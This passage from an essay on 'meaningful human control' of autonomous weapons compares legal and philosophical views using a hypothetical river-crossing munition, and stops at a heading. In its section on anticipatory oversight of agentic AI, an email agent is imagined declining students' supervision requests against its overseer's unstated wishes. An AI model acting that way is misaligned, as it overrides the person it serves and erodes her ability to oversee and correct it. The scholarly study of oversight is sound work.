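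| Case | Did someone choose the target? | Did someone choose the moment? | Can someone still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot bombing a lorry in plain view | Yes | Yes | Until the bomb drops |
| Long-range missile fired at a known building | Yes | Roughly | Only with a radio link |
| Artillery fire on a trench | The trench, but not each soldier | Yes | Not once the shell is in the air |
| Ship's automatic gun with a supervisor | No | No | Yes, if the supervisor is quick enough |
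| River-crossing munition with a jammed link | No | Only within two hours | No |

If a person must intend the attack on each particular target, the munition would have to report the vehicle and wait for an operator to choose it as the target. This requirement deals most directly with the case of the fuel lorry. But a munition that waits for a person to choose its target is no longer autonomous, so the requirement rules out autonomous weapons by definition.

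The demand about the moment of attack is weaker. An operator could meet it without knowing about any vehicle. For instance, the operator could permit the munitions to attack for two minutes at a time and renew the permission only while the troops were still crossing. If the commander cancelled the crossing after half an hour, the attacks would end almost at once. But the munitions would still destroy the fuel lorry if it arrived during one of those periods.

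An operator can stop an attack only if the link is working and they are paying attention. This power would save the lorry if the operator recognised the lorry in time but, as with any override, an attack could go ahead without anyone having intended it. Article 36's 2013 list didn't mention stopping an attack, although Article 36 described the list as incomplete. Roff and Moyes added "timely intervention" but allowed that, for very fast weapons, another system could intervene instead of a person.

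The best support for this weaker demand comes from the existing law of war. Attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC concludes that instructions issued in advance are never enough by themselves, and that a weapon's speed is no excuse if the attacker could feasibly have used a slower one that a person could stop. If users can't recall a weapon, the ICRC wants it to destroy or disable itself once it no longer serves its purpose. The river-crossing munition could do that when its two hours ran out, but not when the commander cancelled the crossing.

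### What counts as one attack

A demand for control over each attack depends on what counts as one attack. The main treaty on the subject, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition doesn't specify whether six strikes by one weapon are six attacks or one.

Suppose the munitions destroy four radars in one field within ten minutes of launch and, an hour later, two more that stand together 15 kilometres away. If the whole operation is one attack, the operator controlled it by launching the munitions, and requiring a human to intend each attack adds little to the commander's-intention view. If each group of radars is a separate attack, a person has to order the munitions to continue after the first four. If each radar is a separate attack, a person has to give six orders.

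The ICRC acknowledges that views differ, but it counts each time the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as a separate attack, however many shots the weapon fires. It holds that all these attacks begin when someone activates the weapon, because people have to make the legal assessments and no person is involved after activation. It compares this to the rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

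On this count the munitions made six attacks, and all six began at launch. Counting attacks one by one therefore makes the judgment before launch more demanding, because that judgment has to cover every possible strike, but it doesn't in itself bring the human decision any closer to the shot. Anyone who wants a decision at the time of the strike needs a separate argument about timing, such as Roff and Moyes's argument that a person must start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant.

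States also disagree about how to weigh civilian harm when strikes are connected. Several, including the United Kingdom and the United States, weigh it against the military advantage of the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this if the strikes really are connected, and its example closely resembles the river crossing. If an army sends loitering weapons against radars as part of an attack on an enemy's air-defence system, it may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack. Destroying one radar helps the troops little while five others still work, but may help them a lot as part of silencing all six. The ICRC insists that the whole attack must be a finite event with definite limits. Considering the attack as a whole helps determine only how much a strike is worth, and doesn't settle whether someone has to choose the target.

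Roff and Moyes worry that autonomous weapons will stretch the meaning of "attack". The law doesn't specify how close together the targets of one attack must be or how long it may last, and a weapon that can hit scattered objects of one class gives armies a reason to call something very large a single attack. Roff and Moyes want the requirement of human control to prevent this. Their argument is somewhat circular, because they also use "attack" to define what people must control. Article 36 (2016) pressed the British government to explain how autonomy would affect the idea of an "individual attack".

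Article 36's 2013 paper suggests a way to avoid this circularity. It allows that one attack may include several target objects, but says control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that require "specific timely consideration". On that basis, several strikes could count as one attack as long as a single assessment of the circumstances is enough to judge them all. Strikes on the four radars in one field would then be one attack, but it would not include strikes on the two radars that the munitions found an hour later and 15 kilometres away.

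### Five levels of human involvement

The British computer scientist Noel Sharkey proposed a five-level scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted it slightly in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019). The table applies their version to the river crossing.

| Level | Who does what | In the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The operator finds a radar on camera and fires at it |
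| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | The munitions report five matches and the operator picks one |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | A munition reports one match and waits for a yes |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, but a person can override it | A munition announces its target and attacks unless told not to |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks within the mission's goals | The munition attacks whatever matches |

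Only levels 4 and 5 are autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Sharkey cares at least as much about the quality of the operator's attention as about the level. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (a campaign group, not the ICRC), level 1 is the ideal. The operator must be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, notice anything that has changed since the planning, have time to deliberate, and be able to abort quickly. Level 2 could be acceptable if the operator deliberates about the options. Sharkey (2018) warns that a ranked list makes deliberation harder, because people tend to accept whatever is at the top unless they have enough time and attention. A level 2 operator who always picks the first item is in practice close to level 5.

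Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single level of human control suits every weapon. The Dutch government's position, that commanders can exercise control while planning, seems to them too lax for weapons that look for targets among civilians. Forbidding all autonomy seems too strict, because it would outlaw defences such as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and rockets and which few people object to. They propose rules that set a minimum level of control according to the mission, the place and the weapon. Each rule has to preserve three roles for people: preventing a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, remaining criminally responsible for what happens, and making sure that a moral agent takes the decisions about life and death.

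The default is level 1 or 2, and states would have to agree on every exception. Level 3 could be enough for a target that planners have already chosen, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. In the 2021 version, level 4 is acceptable only for weapons used purely to defend against objects. Loitering, swarming and machine learning are reasons for stricter control, because they make a weapon harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the limits on time and space are so tight that one can reliably trace the choice of target to a person.

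Under these rules, the operator of the river-crossing munition would have to work at level 1 or 2, because the munition is used on the offensive, it loiters, nobody has located its targets in advance, and civilian vehicles use the roads. Level 3 might be enough if the staff had already located a particular radar. The ICRC's rules would be more lenient in one respect, since they could allow a supervised munition to hunt for radars in an area without civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid this until states had agreed on an exception.

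Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow an operator to fire a salvo of missiles at a particular column of tanks and let the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because the operator chose the column. The British Brimstone missile can instead search a "kill box", an area that an operator has marked out. The operator needs good reason to think the box contains valid targets, since the missile can't loiter and would otherwise be wasted. Amoroso and Tamburrini still find a link missing between the operator and the target, and though they call the case borderline, they wouldn't make an exception for it.

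### Pilots and artillery crews

One objection is that people who fight with ordinary weapons don't meet this standard either. The pilots Ekelhof describes bomb buildings they may never see, relying on other people's judgment, and artillery crews shell soldiers nobody has picked out. If this is acceptable, it is hard to see why autonomous weapons should have to meet a stricter standard.

The pilots are the easier case, because somebody chose each building, and the standard doesn't require that person to be the one who fires.

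Supporters of the view can't require someone to have each victim in mind, or even to know that the victim exists, without ruling out artillery. But they can say that an artillery crew and its commander choose where and when the shells land, so they can ask who is likely to be there at that time. The ICRC distinguishes in roughly this way between weapons whose users apply force to a specific target at a specific time and place and weapons whose users don't. The commander in the river crossing could only ask who might be near any vehicle resembling a radar, anywhere in 400 square kilometres, at some point in the next two hours.

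This reply seems good enough, though it replaces "someone must intend this target" with the more modest "someone must choose what or where the weapon strikes". It also leaves only a difference of degree. Someone who orders an hour-long barrage over a wide area may know less about who is there than someone who launches a munition to search one field for a minute. Supporters could accept that and say the barrage is the one that needs more control. Roff and Moyes leave open how far current practice, with its own limits on human control, should shape what we expect of future weapons.

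Armed forces themselves have sometimes insisted that a human choose the target. The original Brimstone missile worked only in autonomous mode, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan didn't permit. The Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

### A ban under another name

Critics also suspect, with some reason, that "meaningful human control" is a polite way of asking for a ban. Article 36 helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and its 2013 paper says that defining human control should be central to efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that the arguments for human control are largely the same as those for a ban. Kahn (2022) uses Asaro's conclusion, that we can't accept an automated system deciding to take a human life, as a clear statement of what he calls "Prohibitionism".

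Sound arguments could justify a standard that bans something, but the ban is a fair objection to presenting that standard as a compromise. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves attribute the phrase's diplomatic success partly to its "constructive ambiguity", which lets governments with quite different policies endorse it. In a 2024 submission, the UK government said it has no fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that operate without "context appropriate human involvement". If planning counts as appropriate involvement in some contexts, the river-crossing munition might not be fully autonomous in that sense. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, rejects the strong form of the requirement and argues that armed forces can permissibly use weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision.

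Supporters can answer that milder versions of the view would still allow many autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use these weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC's proposed limits would permit much of this use, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions would cover defences against missiles and shells.

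But the milder versions avoid the charge by dropping the requirement that a human intend each attack. Nobody intends to hit the particular missile that a ship's gun shoots down. The supervisor only declines to interfere, and may not have had time to do anything else. If that is acceptable, it is because the gun will almost certainly fire at the right things, whatever anyone intends at the time.

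## The view that the weapon must respond to human reasons

On a third view of autonomous weapons, human control consists largely in the weapon's behaviour varying with people's reasons for and against an attack. A ship's gun, for example, fires at an incoming missile and would hold fire if nothing were coming. If the gun can defend the ship without anyone intending each shot, this may be the reason. On this view, nobody has to intend to hit a particular vehicle, as long as the weapon responds to people's reasons and someone understands it and accepts responsibility for it.

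The standard version of this view comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology. Drawing on a theory about people, they hold that a weapon must meet two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

### Guidance control

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes in their brains, upbringing and circumstances. Compatibilists think they can. Early compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume thought a person was responsible for an action if it came from their own desires and intentions and not from outside force. But someone with a severe phobia or an addiction also acts on their own desires, and we usually hold them less responsible.

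John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza therefore proposed in 1998 that responsibility requires "guidance control". The process by which a person decides must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, a person using it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and would do so. The process must also be the person's own.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the first part with an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help and agrees that they ought to go out, but stays indoors. Victims of brainwashing may respond well to reasons but lack the second part, because the reasons are someone else's. To make a process their own, people must see, on proper evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing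 a coin remains responsible for the outcome.

Guidance control depends on how the actual process would behave in other circumstances, even if the person cannot bring those circumstances about. The idea can therefore be applied to machines. The two philosophers treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people decide and act, and ask whether that larger process responds to reasons. They draw on theories that the human mind extends into tools, though the argument doesn't seem to need such a bold claim, since a military staff with its radios and munitions is a decision-making process in an ordinary enough sense.

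### Tracking facts and tracking reasons

To make "responsive" more precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, Federer is beating Nadal in a Wimbledon final when a viewer goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster fills the time with last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, and switches off. Federer then wins the real match. The viewer's belief that Federer is champion is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because they would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

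For Nozick, a belief has to track the truth. The same pair of conditions applies to a system that tells a soldier whether there are children at a target:

- If there were no children at the target, the system would not report any.
- If there were children at the target, the system would report them.

Both conditions are necessary, because a useless system can meet either one alone. A system that never reports children meets the first, and a system that always reports them meets the second.

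The weapon must also track reasons. The two philosophers describe this requirement in prose, but it can take the same form:

- If the relevant human reasons counted against the attack, the weapon would not attack.
- If the relevant human reasons counted in favour of the attack, the weapon would attack.

A weapon could pass the factual test and fail this one if, for instance, its camera detected the children every time but it fired anyway. Software that works with probabilities can still qualify, but people have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. The answer depends partly on whether they measure errors per vehicle or per operation, because even a munition that mistakes only one vehicle in a thousand for a radar may well hit a wrong one during a busy operation.

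### The test at the river crossing

Suppose the vehicle the munition destroyed really was an enemy radar, alone in a field, while the troops were crossing, so the strike achieved what everyone involved wanted. The munition may still not have been under human control, because it might have attacked in the same way if there had been a hospital next door. If so, the commander was right by luck, like the tennis viewer. On this view, even a lawful and successful strike can be outside human control, which neither of the first two views implies.

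The table shows how the river-crossing munition would do in other circumstances.

| Suppose that | With a jammed link | With a working link and an attentive operator |
|---|---|---|
| The radar stood alone and the troops were crossing | Attacks | Attacks |
| The vehicle were a fuel lorry that matched the profile | Attacks | Holds fire if the operator recognises the lorry in time |
| The radar stood beside a hospital on the staff's map | Holds fire | Holds fire |
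| The radar stood beside a field hospital that opened that morning | Attacks | Holds fire if the operator learns of the hospital in time |
| The commander had cancelled the crossing | Attacks | Breaks off when the operator recalls it |

The munition spares the hospital only because the staff drew a forbidden zone around it on the map. If the patients had left a week earlier and an enemy radar had moved into the empty building, the munition would still hold fire, because it tracks the map rather than how the building is being used. Similarly, software that recognised radars by some accidental feature of its training pictures would fail the test even if it scored perfectly on those pictures.

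The two right-hand columns differ because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their test to the whole arrangement of people, devices and institutions. This makes the test easier to pass, because the munition doesn't need to understand why anyone would cross a river, as long as news of the cancellation reaches it. But the result can change during a mission, because an arrangement that relies on a radio link to respond to reasons stops responding to them when the enemy jams the link.

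A system can also pass the test if its surroundings are changed. The two philosophers suggest that a driverless car that can't deal with cyclists could still be under control if it had its own lane. Similarly, munitions sent into an uninhabited desert would have no hospital to overlook. This argument leads to limits similar to those the International Committee of the Red Cross wants, though by a different route. But restricting the munitions to a desert would not make them respond if the commander cancelled the crossing.

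The account falls somewhere between the first two views. The legal scholar Mark Roorda had argued that NATO's targeting procedures are enough to keep autonomous weapons under control, even if no one is involved in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that people can exercise control from far away and long before an attack, but not that existing procedures are enough for every future weapon. They agree with Asaro and Sharkey that the robots of 2018 couldn't follow the legal reasoning that an attack requires, and that letting them start attacks unsupervised in a disorderly environment would not be meaningful human control. But they don't accept that a person will always need to decide on an attack shortly beforehand.

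### Tracing

The second condition deals with cases in which nobody is in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving properly when the crash happens, but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink. Philosophers say that responsibility traces back to that decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person to everyone who designs or uses a machine. At least one of those people must meet both of these requirements:

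- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them morally responsible for those effects.

The same person must both understand what the weapon can do and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the munition's programmers know that their threshold will cause it to mistake some fuel lorries for radars, but assume that commanders will allow for this. The commander accepts full responsibility for the strike but believes, after a short training course, that the munition can tell a lorry from a radar. Neither meets both requirements, because the programmers have only the knowledge and the commander has only the sense of responsibility. The two philosophers say this is arguably a responsibility gap, even though nobody meant to misuse the weapon.

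Commanders may find the first requirement hard to meet. The paper cites Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. These considerations include the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision the mission may need, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take over its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general may be unable to assess all this even if an official procedure requires it. The second requirement is no easier to meet, because people who rely on computers to make decisions may come to feel less responsible for what they decide.

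The phrase "in a position to understand" covers a commander who had the munition's manual but never opened it. That seems enough to blame the commander afterwards. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent harm, and having an unread manual doesn't help a commander do that.

They come closer to this aim with the example of a pilot whose aircraft can steer itself away from a collision. Before take-off, the pilot ought to check whether the system will let them do what they may later have to do, and its designers ought to make that check feasible. Likewise, the commander at the river crossing should ask before launch whether anyone can recall the munitions, and the designers should be able to say how often the threshold is wrong.

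They also discuss a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They conclude that this weapon passes both tests, because the commander understands it and can expect to answer for it, and because it responds to the commander's reasons, though these are the wrong ones. They say that meaningful human control is necessary for acceptable use but not sufficient. Their conclusion that the weapon passes is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which requires a weapon to respond to the *moral* reasons relevant in the circumstances, since a wish to win by unlawful means doesn't seem to be one of them.

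### The proximity scale

The account so far leaves open which reasons matter, and whose. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to clarify this for cars that can switch between a human driver and an automated one. They start from the Dutch traffic psychologist John Michon's division of driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control. On a loose reading of Michon, people are in control as long as the car follows their general plan, even if they have no idea how it does so. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard is too weak to prevent accidents or to show who is responsible for them.

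Their alternative is a "proximity scale", which orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. Momentary intentions, such as braking or steering right, are nearest, followed by plans, such as getting home, and then norms and values. Typically, drivers hold the nearest reasons, governments hold more remote ones, which they express in laws, and society as a whole holds the most general ones. Remote reasons are usually earlier and more complex than near ones, and they affect the car only through the nearer ones. The plan to get home, for example, works through a series of turns.

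The order of the reasons matters, not the length of any delay. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle away from a crater on Mars is acting on a momentary intention, even though the vehicle turns about 14 minutes later. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also treat tracking as a matter of degree, which suits weapons because no weapon responds to every relevant reason.

Their main example is a crash in 2016. A Tesla Model S was driving on its "Autopilot" setting when a lorry crossed the road. The car's sensors didn't recognise the lorry, and the crash killed the driver. Tesla argued in its defence that the driver should have been ready to take over and had ignored several warnings.

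The two authors observe that a car of this type does everything the driver directly tells it to do. It would have stopped if he had braked in time, and it allowed him to let go of the controls, as he intended. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car failed to carry out that intention in two ways. It did not detect that he was in no state to intervene, when it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane, and it later did not detect the lorry. A system can therefore carry out every proximal intention of its user and still defeat a distal one, such as arriving safely.

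Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control, because a better car would respond to the driver's plan as well as to the pedals. This is their main disagreement with people who want a human to decide on each attack. On their view, an operator with a finger on a button adds control only if this makes the whole system more responsive to human reasons.

Something similar could happen at the river. The munitions launch on command, stay inside the area, attack only what matches the profile, and stop after two hours. But suppose they are all spent on fuel lorries, while a real radar keeps working under a net that hides its shape. They would have operated within every instruction without achieving the commander's purpose. In one respect this is worse than the car crash, because the driver could have braked, whereas nobody can stop a munition if its link is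 jammed.

### A scale for the river crossing

The same scale for the munition might look like this, with the reasons that act most directly on it at the top.

| Reason | Typical holder | How it reaches the munition |
|---|---|---|
| To attack this vehicle, or to spare it | The operator if the link works, otherwise nobody | A command over the link |
| To treat a close enough match as a radar | The designers | The matching threshold |
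| To launch now | The operator | The launch command |
| To silence the radars while the troops cross | The commander | The area, the clock and the choice of profile |
| To keep attacks away from hospitals | The armed force, in its rules of engagement | Forbidden zones on the map |
| To attack only military targets, and never at excessive cost to civilians | States, in the law of war | Only through the choices above |

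The designers' reasons are hard to rank. In a car, the reasons that explain the smallest details of its behaviour are usually the most recent, because the driver decides to brake just before braking. In a munition that searches for its own targets, a threshold that the designers set a year before the strike explains the smallest detail, namely which vehicle it hits. It seems better to rank the reasons by influence than by time, because ranking by time would put the designers after the commander and might suggest that they had less to do with the strike. Ranking by influence puts them second. If the enemy jams the link and the operator drops out, they come first, and the nearest human reason is their year-old judgement about vehicles in general.

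The law can affect the munition only if the people listed above the munition in the table translate the law into a form it can use. If the designers gave the munition no way to represent a surrendering crew, neither the law nor the commander can make it spare one, though an operator with a working link perhaps could.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, criticises Kwik's framework for weapons on similar grounds. Kwik's framework concentrates on the operator and leaves out the other people who influence a weapon, as well as the remote influence of governments and society, though Calvert thinks this was deliberate. In research on cars, Calvert and others have added the vehicle and its surroundings to the proximity scale and proposed a score for how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. An army that scored its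 munitions this way would have to acknowledge that the operator contributes little once the link fails.

### Umbrello's two levels

*Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) combines this account with Ekelhof's description of how armed forces plan an air strike. It distinguishes two levels of control. At the operational level, planners choose the target, the weapon and the area, and estimate the harm to civilians. At the design level, engineers build a weapon that meets the tracking and tracing conditions.

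He argues that neither level works without the other. Careful planners may choose the wrong weapon if they don't understand what it will do, and engineers who don't know how armed forces plan may build one that can't follow a plan. He therefore wants operational planners on the design team. He says a commander who doesn't understand how a weapon works isn't in meaningful control of it, even with a kill switch, although its designers might be. If both levels work properly, he thinks even "full" autonomy is unproblematic, because planning constrains a weapon much as it constrains a soldier. He adds that he isn't advocating such weapons.

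Umbrello then considers the objection that an autonomous weapon might kill civilians. If the deaths occur inside the planned area and within the harm that planners accepted as proportionate, they trace back to the briefing and don't show that the weapon was out of control. He calls it "technical recalcitrance" when the weapon kills more civilians than the planners accepted. In that case, one should examine the weapon's history to see whether its designers made it as responsive as possible to the intentions of the people involved.

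If they didn't, he writes, the weapon "was under MHC" (meaningful human control). A "not" seems to be missing, because the printed sentence contradicts the rest of the article, and he immediately concludes that planners shouldn't have chosen such a weapon and that using it was unlawful.

Even with the "not" restored, the fuel lorry is a problem for Umbrello. Suppose the staff accepted that the operation might kill two civilians, and the munition kills one, the driver of a lorry that it misidentified as a radar. The number is within the estimate, so by Umbrello's first answer, nothing seems to have gone wrong with control. But the staff were thinking of bystanders near a radar and never accepted a civilian lorry as a target. The tracking test gives the better answer, because the munition didn't hold fire when the vehicle was a lorry. Umbrello may also be too quick to call the use of an unresponsive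 weapon unlawful, since a weapon can have faults that careful testing doesn't reveal.

He admits that planning may not be enough for weapons on the ground, where situations often change, and he suggests that any ban should distinguish between ground, air and naval weapons. But the river-crossing munition, though it flies, has no coordinates for its targets as Ekelhof's pilots do, so planning has the same weakness for it as for ground weapons.

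### Reasons that move people and reasons that justify

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that everyone in this debate has been unclear about whether a weapon should track the reasons that move people (motivating reasons) or those that really count for or against an action (normative reasons). In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. People can be wrong about the facts, as Alida would be here, or about what the facts give them reason to do.

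Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, as well as Umbrello, describe tracking mainly in terms of intentions, plans and goals, which are closer to motivating reasons than to normative ones. Veluwenkamp replies that guidance control makes sense only with normative reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons when she takes the drug, but she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. Someone under hypnosis also acts on motivating reasons without having control. The distinction between the two kinds of reasons applies all along the proximity scale, because a momentary intention and a lifelong plan can each rest on a mistake.

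He seems to be right about what the theory requires, and for a weapon the difference could be large. Suppose the commander believes that a village near the river is empty, but families are hiding in its cellars. A weapon that tracks the commander's intentions would attack a radar in the village square, while one that tracks normative reasons would hold fire. His reading also changes the result for the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. That weapon would fail the tracking test, so nobody would have to describe an indiscriminate attack as properly controlled. The commander would still be responsible, because the tracing condition would still be met.

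The drawback is that a weapon could respond perfectly to good reasons without responding to what anyone involved wanted. It would behave well, but it would be odd to say that people were controlling it. Few armed forces would buy a munition that might override a commander's decision because of what its sensors detected.

### Why shared reasons don't show who is responsible

Veluwenkamp's second objection is about responsibility. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm, and the account's supporters give tracking an important part in this. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for example, say that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps determine who is in control of it. But if everyone shares the same normative reasons, tracking can't help determine who is responsible. The account is therefore incompatible with any moral theory on which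 all reasons are shared.

Philosophers call shared reasons "agent-neutral". For example, anyone has a reason to visit a woman in hospital if a visit would make her happy. Only her children have the reason that she is their mother, which is "agent-relative". According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

The hospital beside the radar illustrates the third premise. The danger to its patients gives the operator, the commander, the designers and the defence minister the same reason against firing. Whether the munition responds to that reason and spares the hospital or fails to respond and hits it, we cannot tell from the result which of them should answer for it.

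To support the first premise, Veluwenkamp imagines an account on which a system is under control if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. That aim is admirable, but the account doesn't help us find out who is responsible if the system kills someone unjustly. He also separates the question of whether anyone is responsible from the question of whether we can tell who it is, and thinks a good account has to answer both.

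He sees three ways out. Supporters could deny that all reasons are shared, which would mean rejecting some widely held moral theories. They could go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would lose the support of theories of individual responsibility. The third option, which he prefers, is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and rely on tracing alone.

The river crossing supports his preference. Tracking is a good test of whether the munition behaved as it should. Who answers for the lorry depends on who knew about the threshold and who had accepted responsibility for the strike, which are questions about tracing. But that leaves tracing alone to determine who answers, and it identifies no one when knowledge and responsibility lie with different people.

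### Control set in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues replied to Veluwenkamp in September 2026 in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a paper about AI agents in general (programs that plan and carry out long series of actions for someone). They imagine a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every message, she gains almost nothing from having the agent. If she only looks at overall patterns afterwards, she may find out too late that it has mostly been turning down students who wanted supervision, a pattern she would never have approved even though the agent had a sensible reason each time.

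Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an agent control it mainly in advance, through a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her. After the agent acts, she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. They present this as a practical way to make a system track distal reasons.

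The commander's preparations for the river crossing seem rather sparse by comparison. They set limits, but they include no factors for the munitions to take into account and no conditions that require human confirmation. Some conditions would be easy to add, such as requiring a munition to report any doubtful match and wait, or to stop attacking after ten minutes without contact.

The cycle of inspection and revision is harder to apply to a weapon. The research leader can apologise to the students and change the agenda, but the munition's first mistake may kill a lorry driver. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft agendas in simulation, and for a weapon most of the learning would have to happen there.

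Their answer to the problem of shared reasons is that the agenda contains reasons that belong to a role. The research leader has to protect her students' supervision because she is their supervisor, and keep certain work confidential because she belongs to a particular institution. Everyone may have some reason to respect confidentiality, but it is on this agenda because of her position, so the agent tracks *her* reasons. Likewise, everyone has a reason to protect hospital patients, but it is the commander's job to find out where the hospitals are before launching munitions.

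This is only a partial answer, because the role identifies the commander, and one could look up whose job it was to check for hospitals without knowing what the munition tracked. Veluwenkamp could accept this and still say that tracking doesn't assign responsibility. Baum and colleagues restrict their account to cases in which someone has such a role.

They add a form of responsibility that doesn't depend on fault, which they call "strict moral answerability". If the research leader's role required her to guard against a kind of harm and it occurs, she owes an explanation because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This holds even if she did everything right and couldn't have foreseen the harm. She doesn't necessarily deserve blame, since she may be able to show that she wasn't at fault or had a good excuse. On this basis the commander would have to account for the fuel lorry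 even after faultless planning.

Baum and colleagues also distinguish four ways in which control set in advance can fail. Applied to the munitions, they are roughly these:

- The staff leave something out, such as field hospitals.
- The software has no way to represent something the staff did specify, such as stopping if the commander cancels the crossing.
- A munition ignores a limit that it does have, and leaves the area.
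- Nobody reads the records of earlier strikes, which would have shown that the threshold was too loose.

The staff are responsible for explaining the first failure, and the manufacturer for explaining the second and third. Whoever should have read the records is responsible for the fourth, unless the munitions kept no records that a person could use.

The authors limit their account to a single person overseeing one or more systems, leaving out oversight shared by several people and oversight by an institution. An autonomous weapon usually involves both, so the account covers at most the commander's part.

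### When the reasons conflict

The people on the scale won't always agree. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple two-rule scheme as an illustration. The system responds to a near reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more remote one. Among the reasons that remain, it responds to the nearest.

They tell two stories about it. Lucy is driving home manually in thick fog when her car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen. The car overrides her intention to drive straight on because it conflicts with her plan to get home safely. Later John comes to the same spot, knows he ought to stop and help, and tries to drive past. His car disconnects the pedals and steering wheel and pulls over, because the legal duty to help is a more remote reason than his plan. The authors don't advocate cars like John's, and they say other schemes could give the driver more freedom.

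For weapons, the scheme works well in one direction. If an operator orders an attack on a radar beside a hospital, and the munition has the hospital on its map, the law overrides the operator and the munition holds fire. But suppose the operator sees on camera that the radar's crew are waving a white cloth, and orders the munition to break off. The commander's plan to silence every radar is more remote than the operator's intention, so under the first rule the munition attacks anyway. The law supports the operator's order and is more remote still, but it can prevail only if the munition recognises the surrender. The operator has already recognised it, but the scheme doesn't use that information.

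How remote a reason is from the attack is a poor guide to which reason should take priority. A safer rule would let the munition attack only within the limits set by the law, the armed force and the commander, and would let the operator stop it at any time. This also avoids the worry about a munition overriding its commander's decisions, because it could sometimes hold fire despite an order to attack but could never attack against orders.

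Such a rule has drawbacks, since an overcautious operator could leave the troops exposed, and a ship's gun often has to be fired without waiting for anyone. The rule also doesn't help when holding fire is dangerous too. If the munition spares the radar beside the hospital, that radar may guide a missile to an aircraft protecting the crossing. The commander has a duty to both the patients and the aircrew, and the scale doesn't determine which duty should prevail.

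Baum and colleagues discuss conflicts like this between one person's roles, as when a student urgently needs help on the day a funder expects a report. They say the agenda has to settle such conflicts explicitly, and that people may not notice they had a choice until the agent has acted on a default. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave the choice of reasons to policy-makers and expect reasonable people to disagree about it. If nobody at the river crossing makes the choice, the munition will still act on a default, in practice the designers' threshold and the zones on the staff's map.

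## The view that some shots match no one's intention

A munition at the river crossing that destroys a fuel lorry and kills its civilian driver does something nobody wanted. The commander meant to silence radars, the designers meant their software to recognise them, and the operator meant to carry out an order. On the fourth view, a strike like this matches no one's intention, and in at least some such cases nobody can fairly answer for it.

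The second claim doesn't follow from the first. We blame a driver who runs someone over while reading a message, even though the driver didn't intend to hit anyone. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to answer although no one meets the conditions for being held responsible. The strike on the lorry is a responsibility gap only if nobody intended it and nobody was careless.

Two versions of the case help to test this. In the first, tests have shown that the munitions mistake about one vehicle in a thousand for a radar. The commander knows this, expects about 500 other vehicles in the area, and launches. In the second, the munitions made no mistakes in tests on thousands of vehicles, but none of those vehicles was a lorry with a folded crane behind the cab. The software always mistakes such a crane for a radar antenna, and a lorry with one drives through the area that day.

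### The argument for a gap

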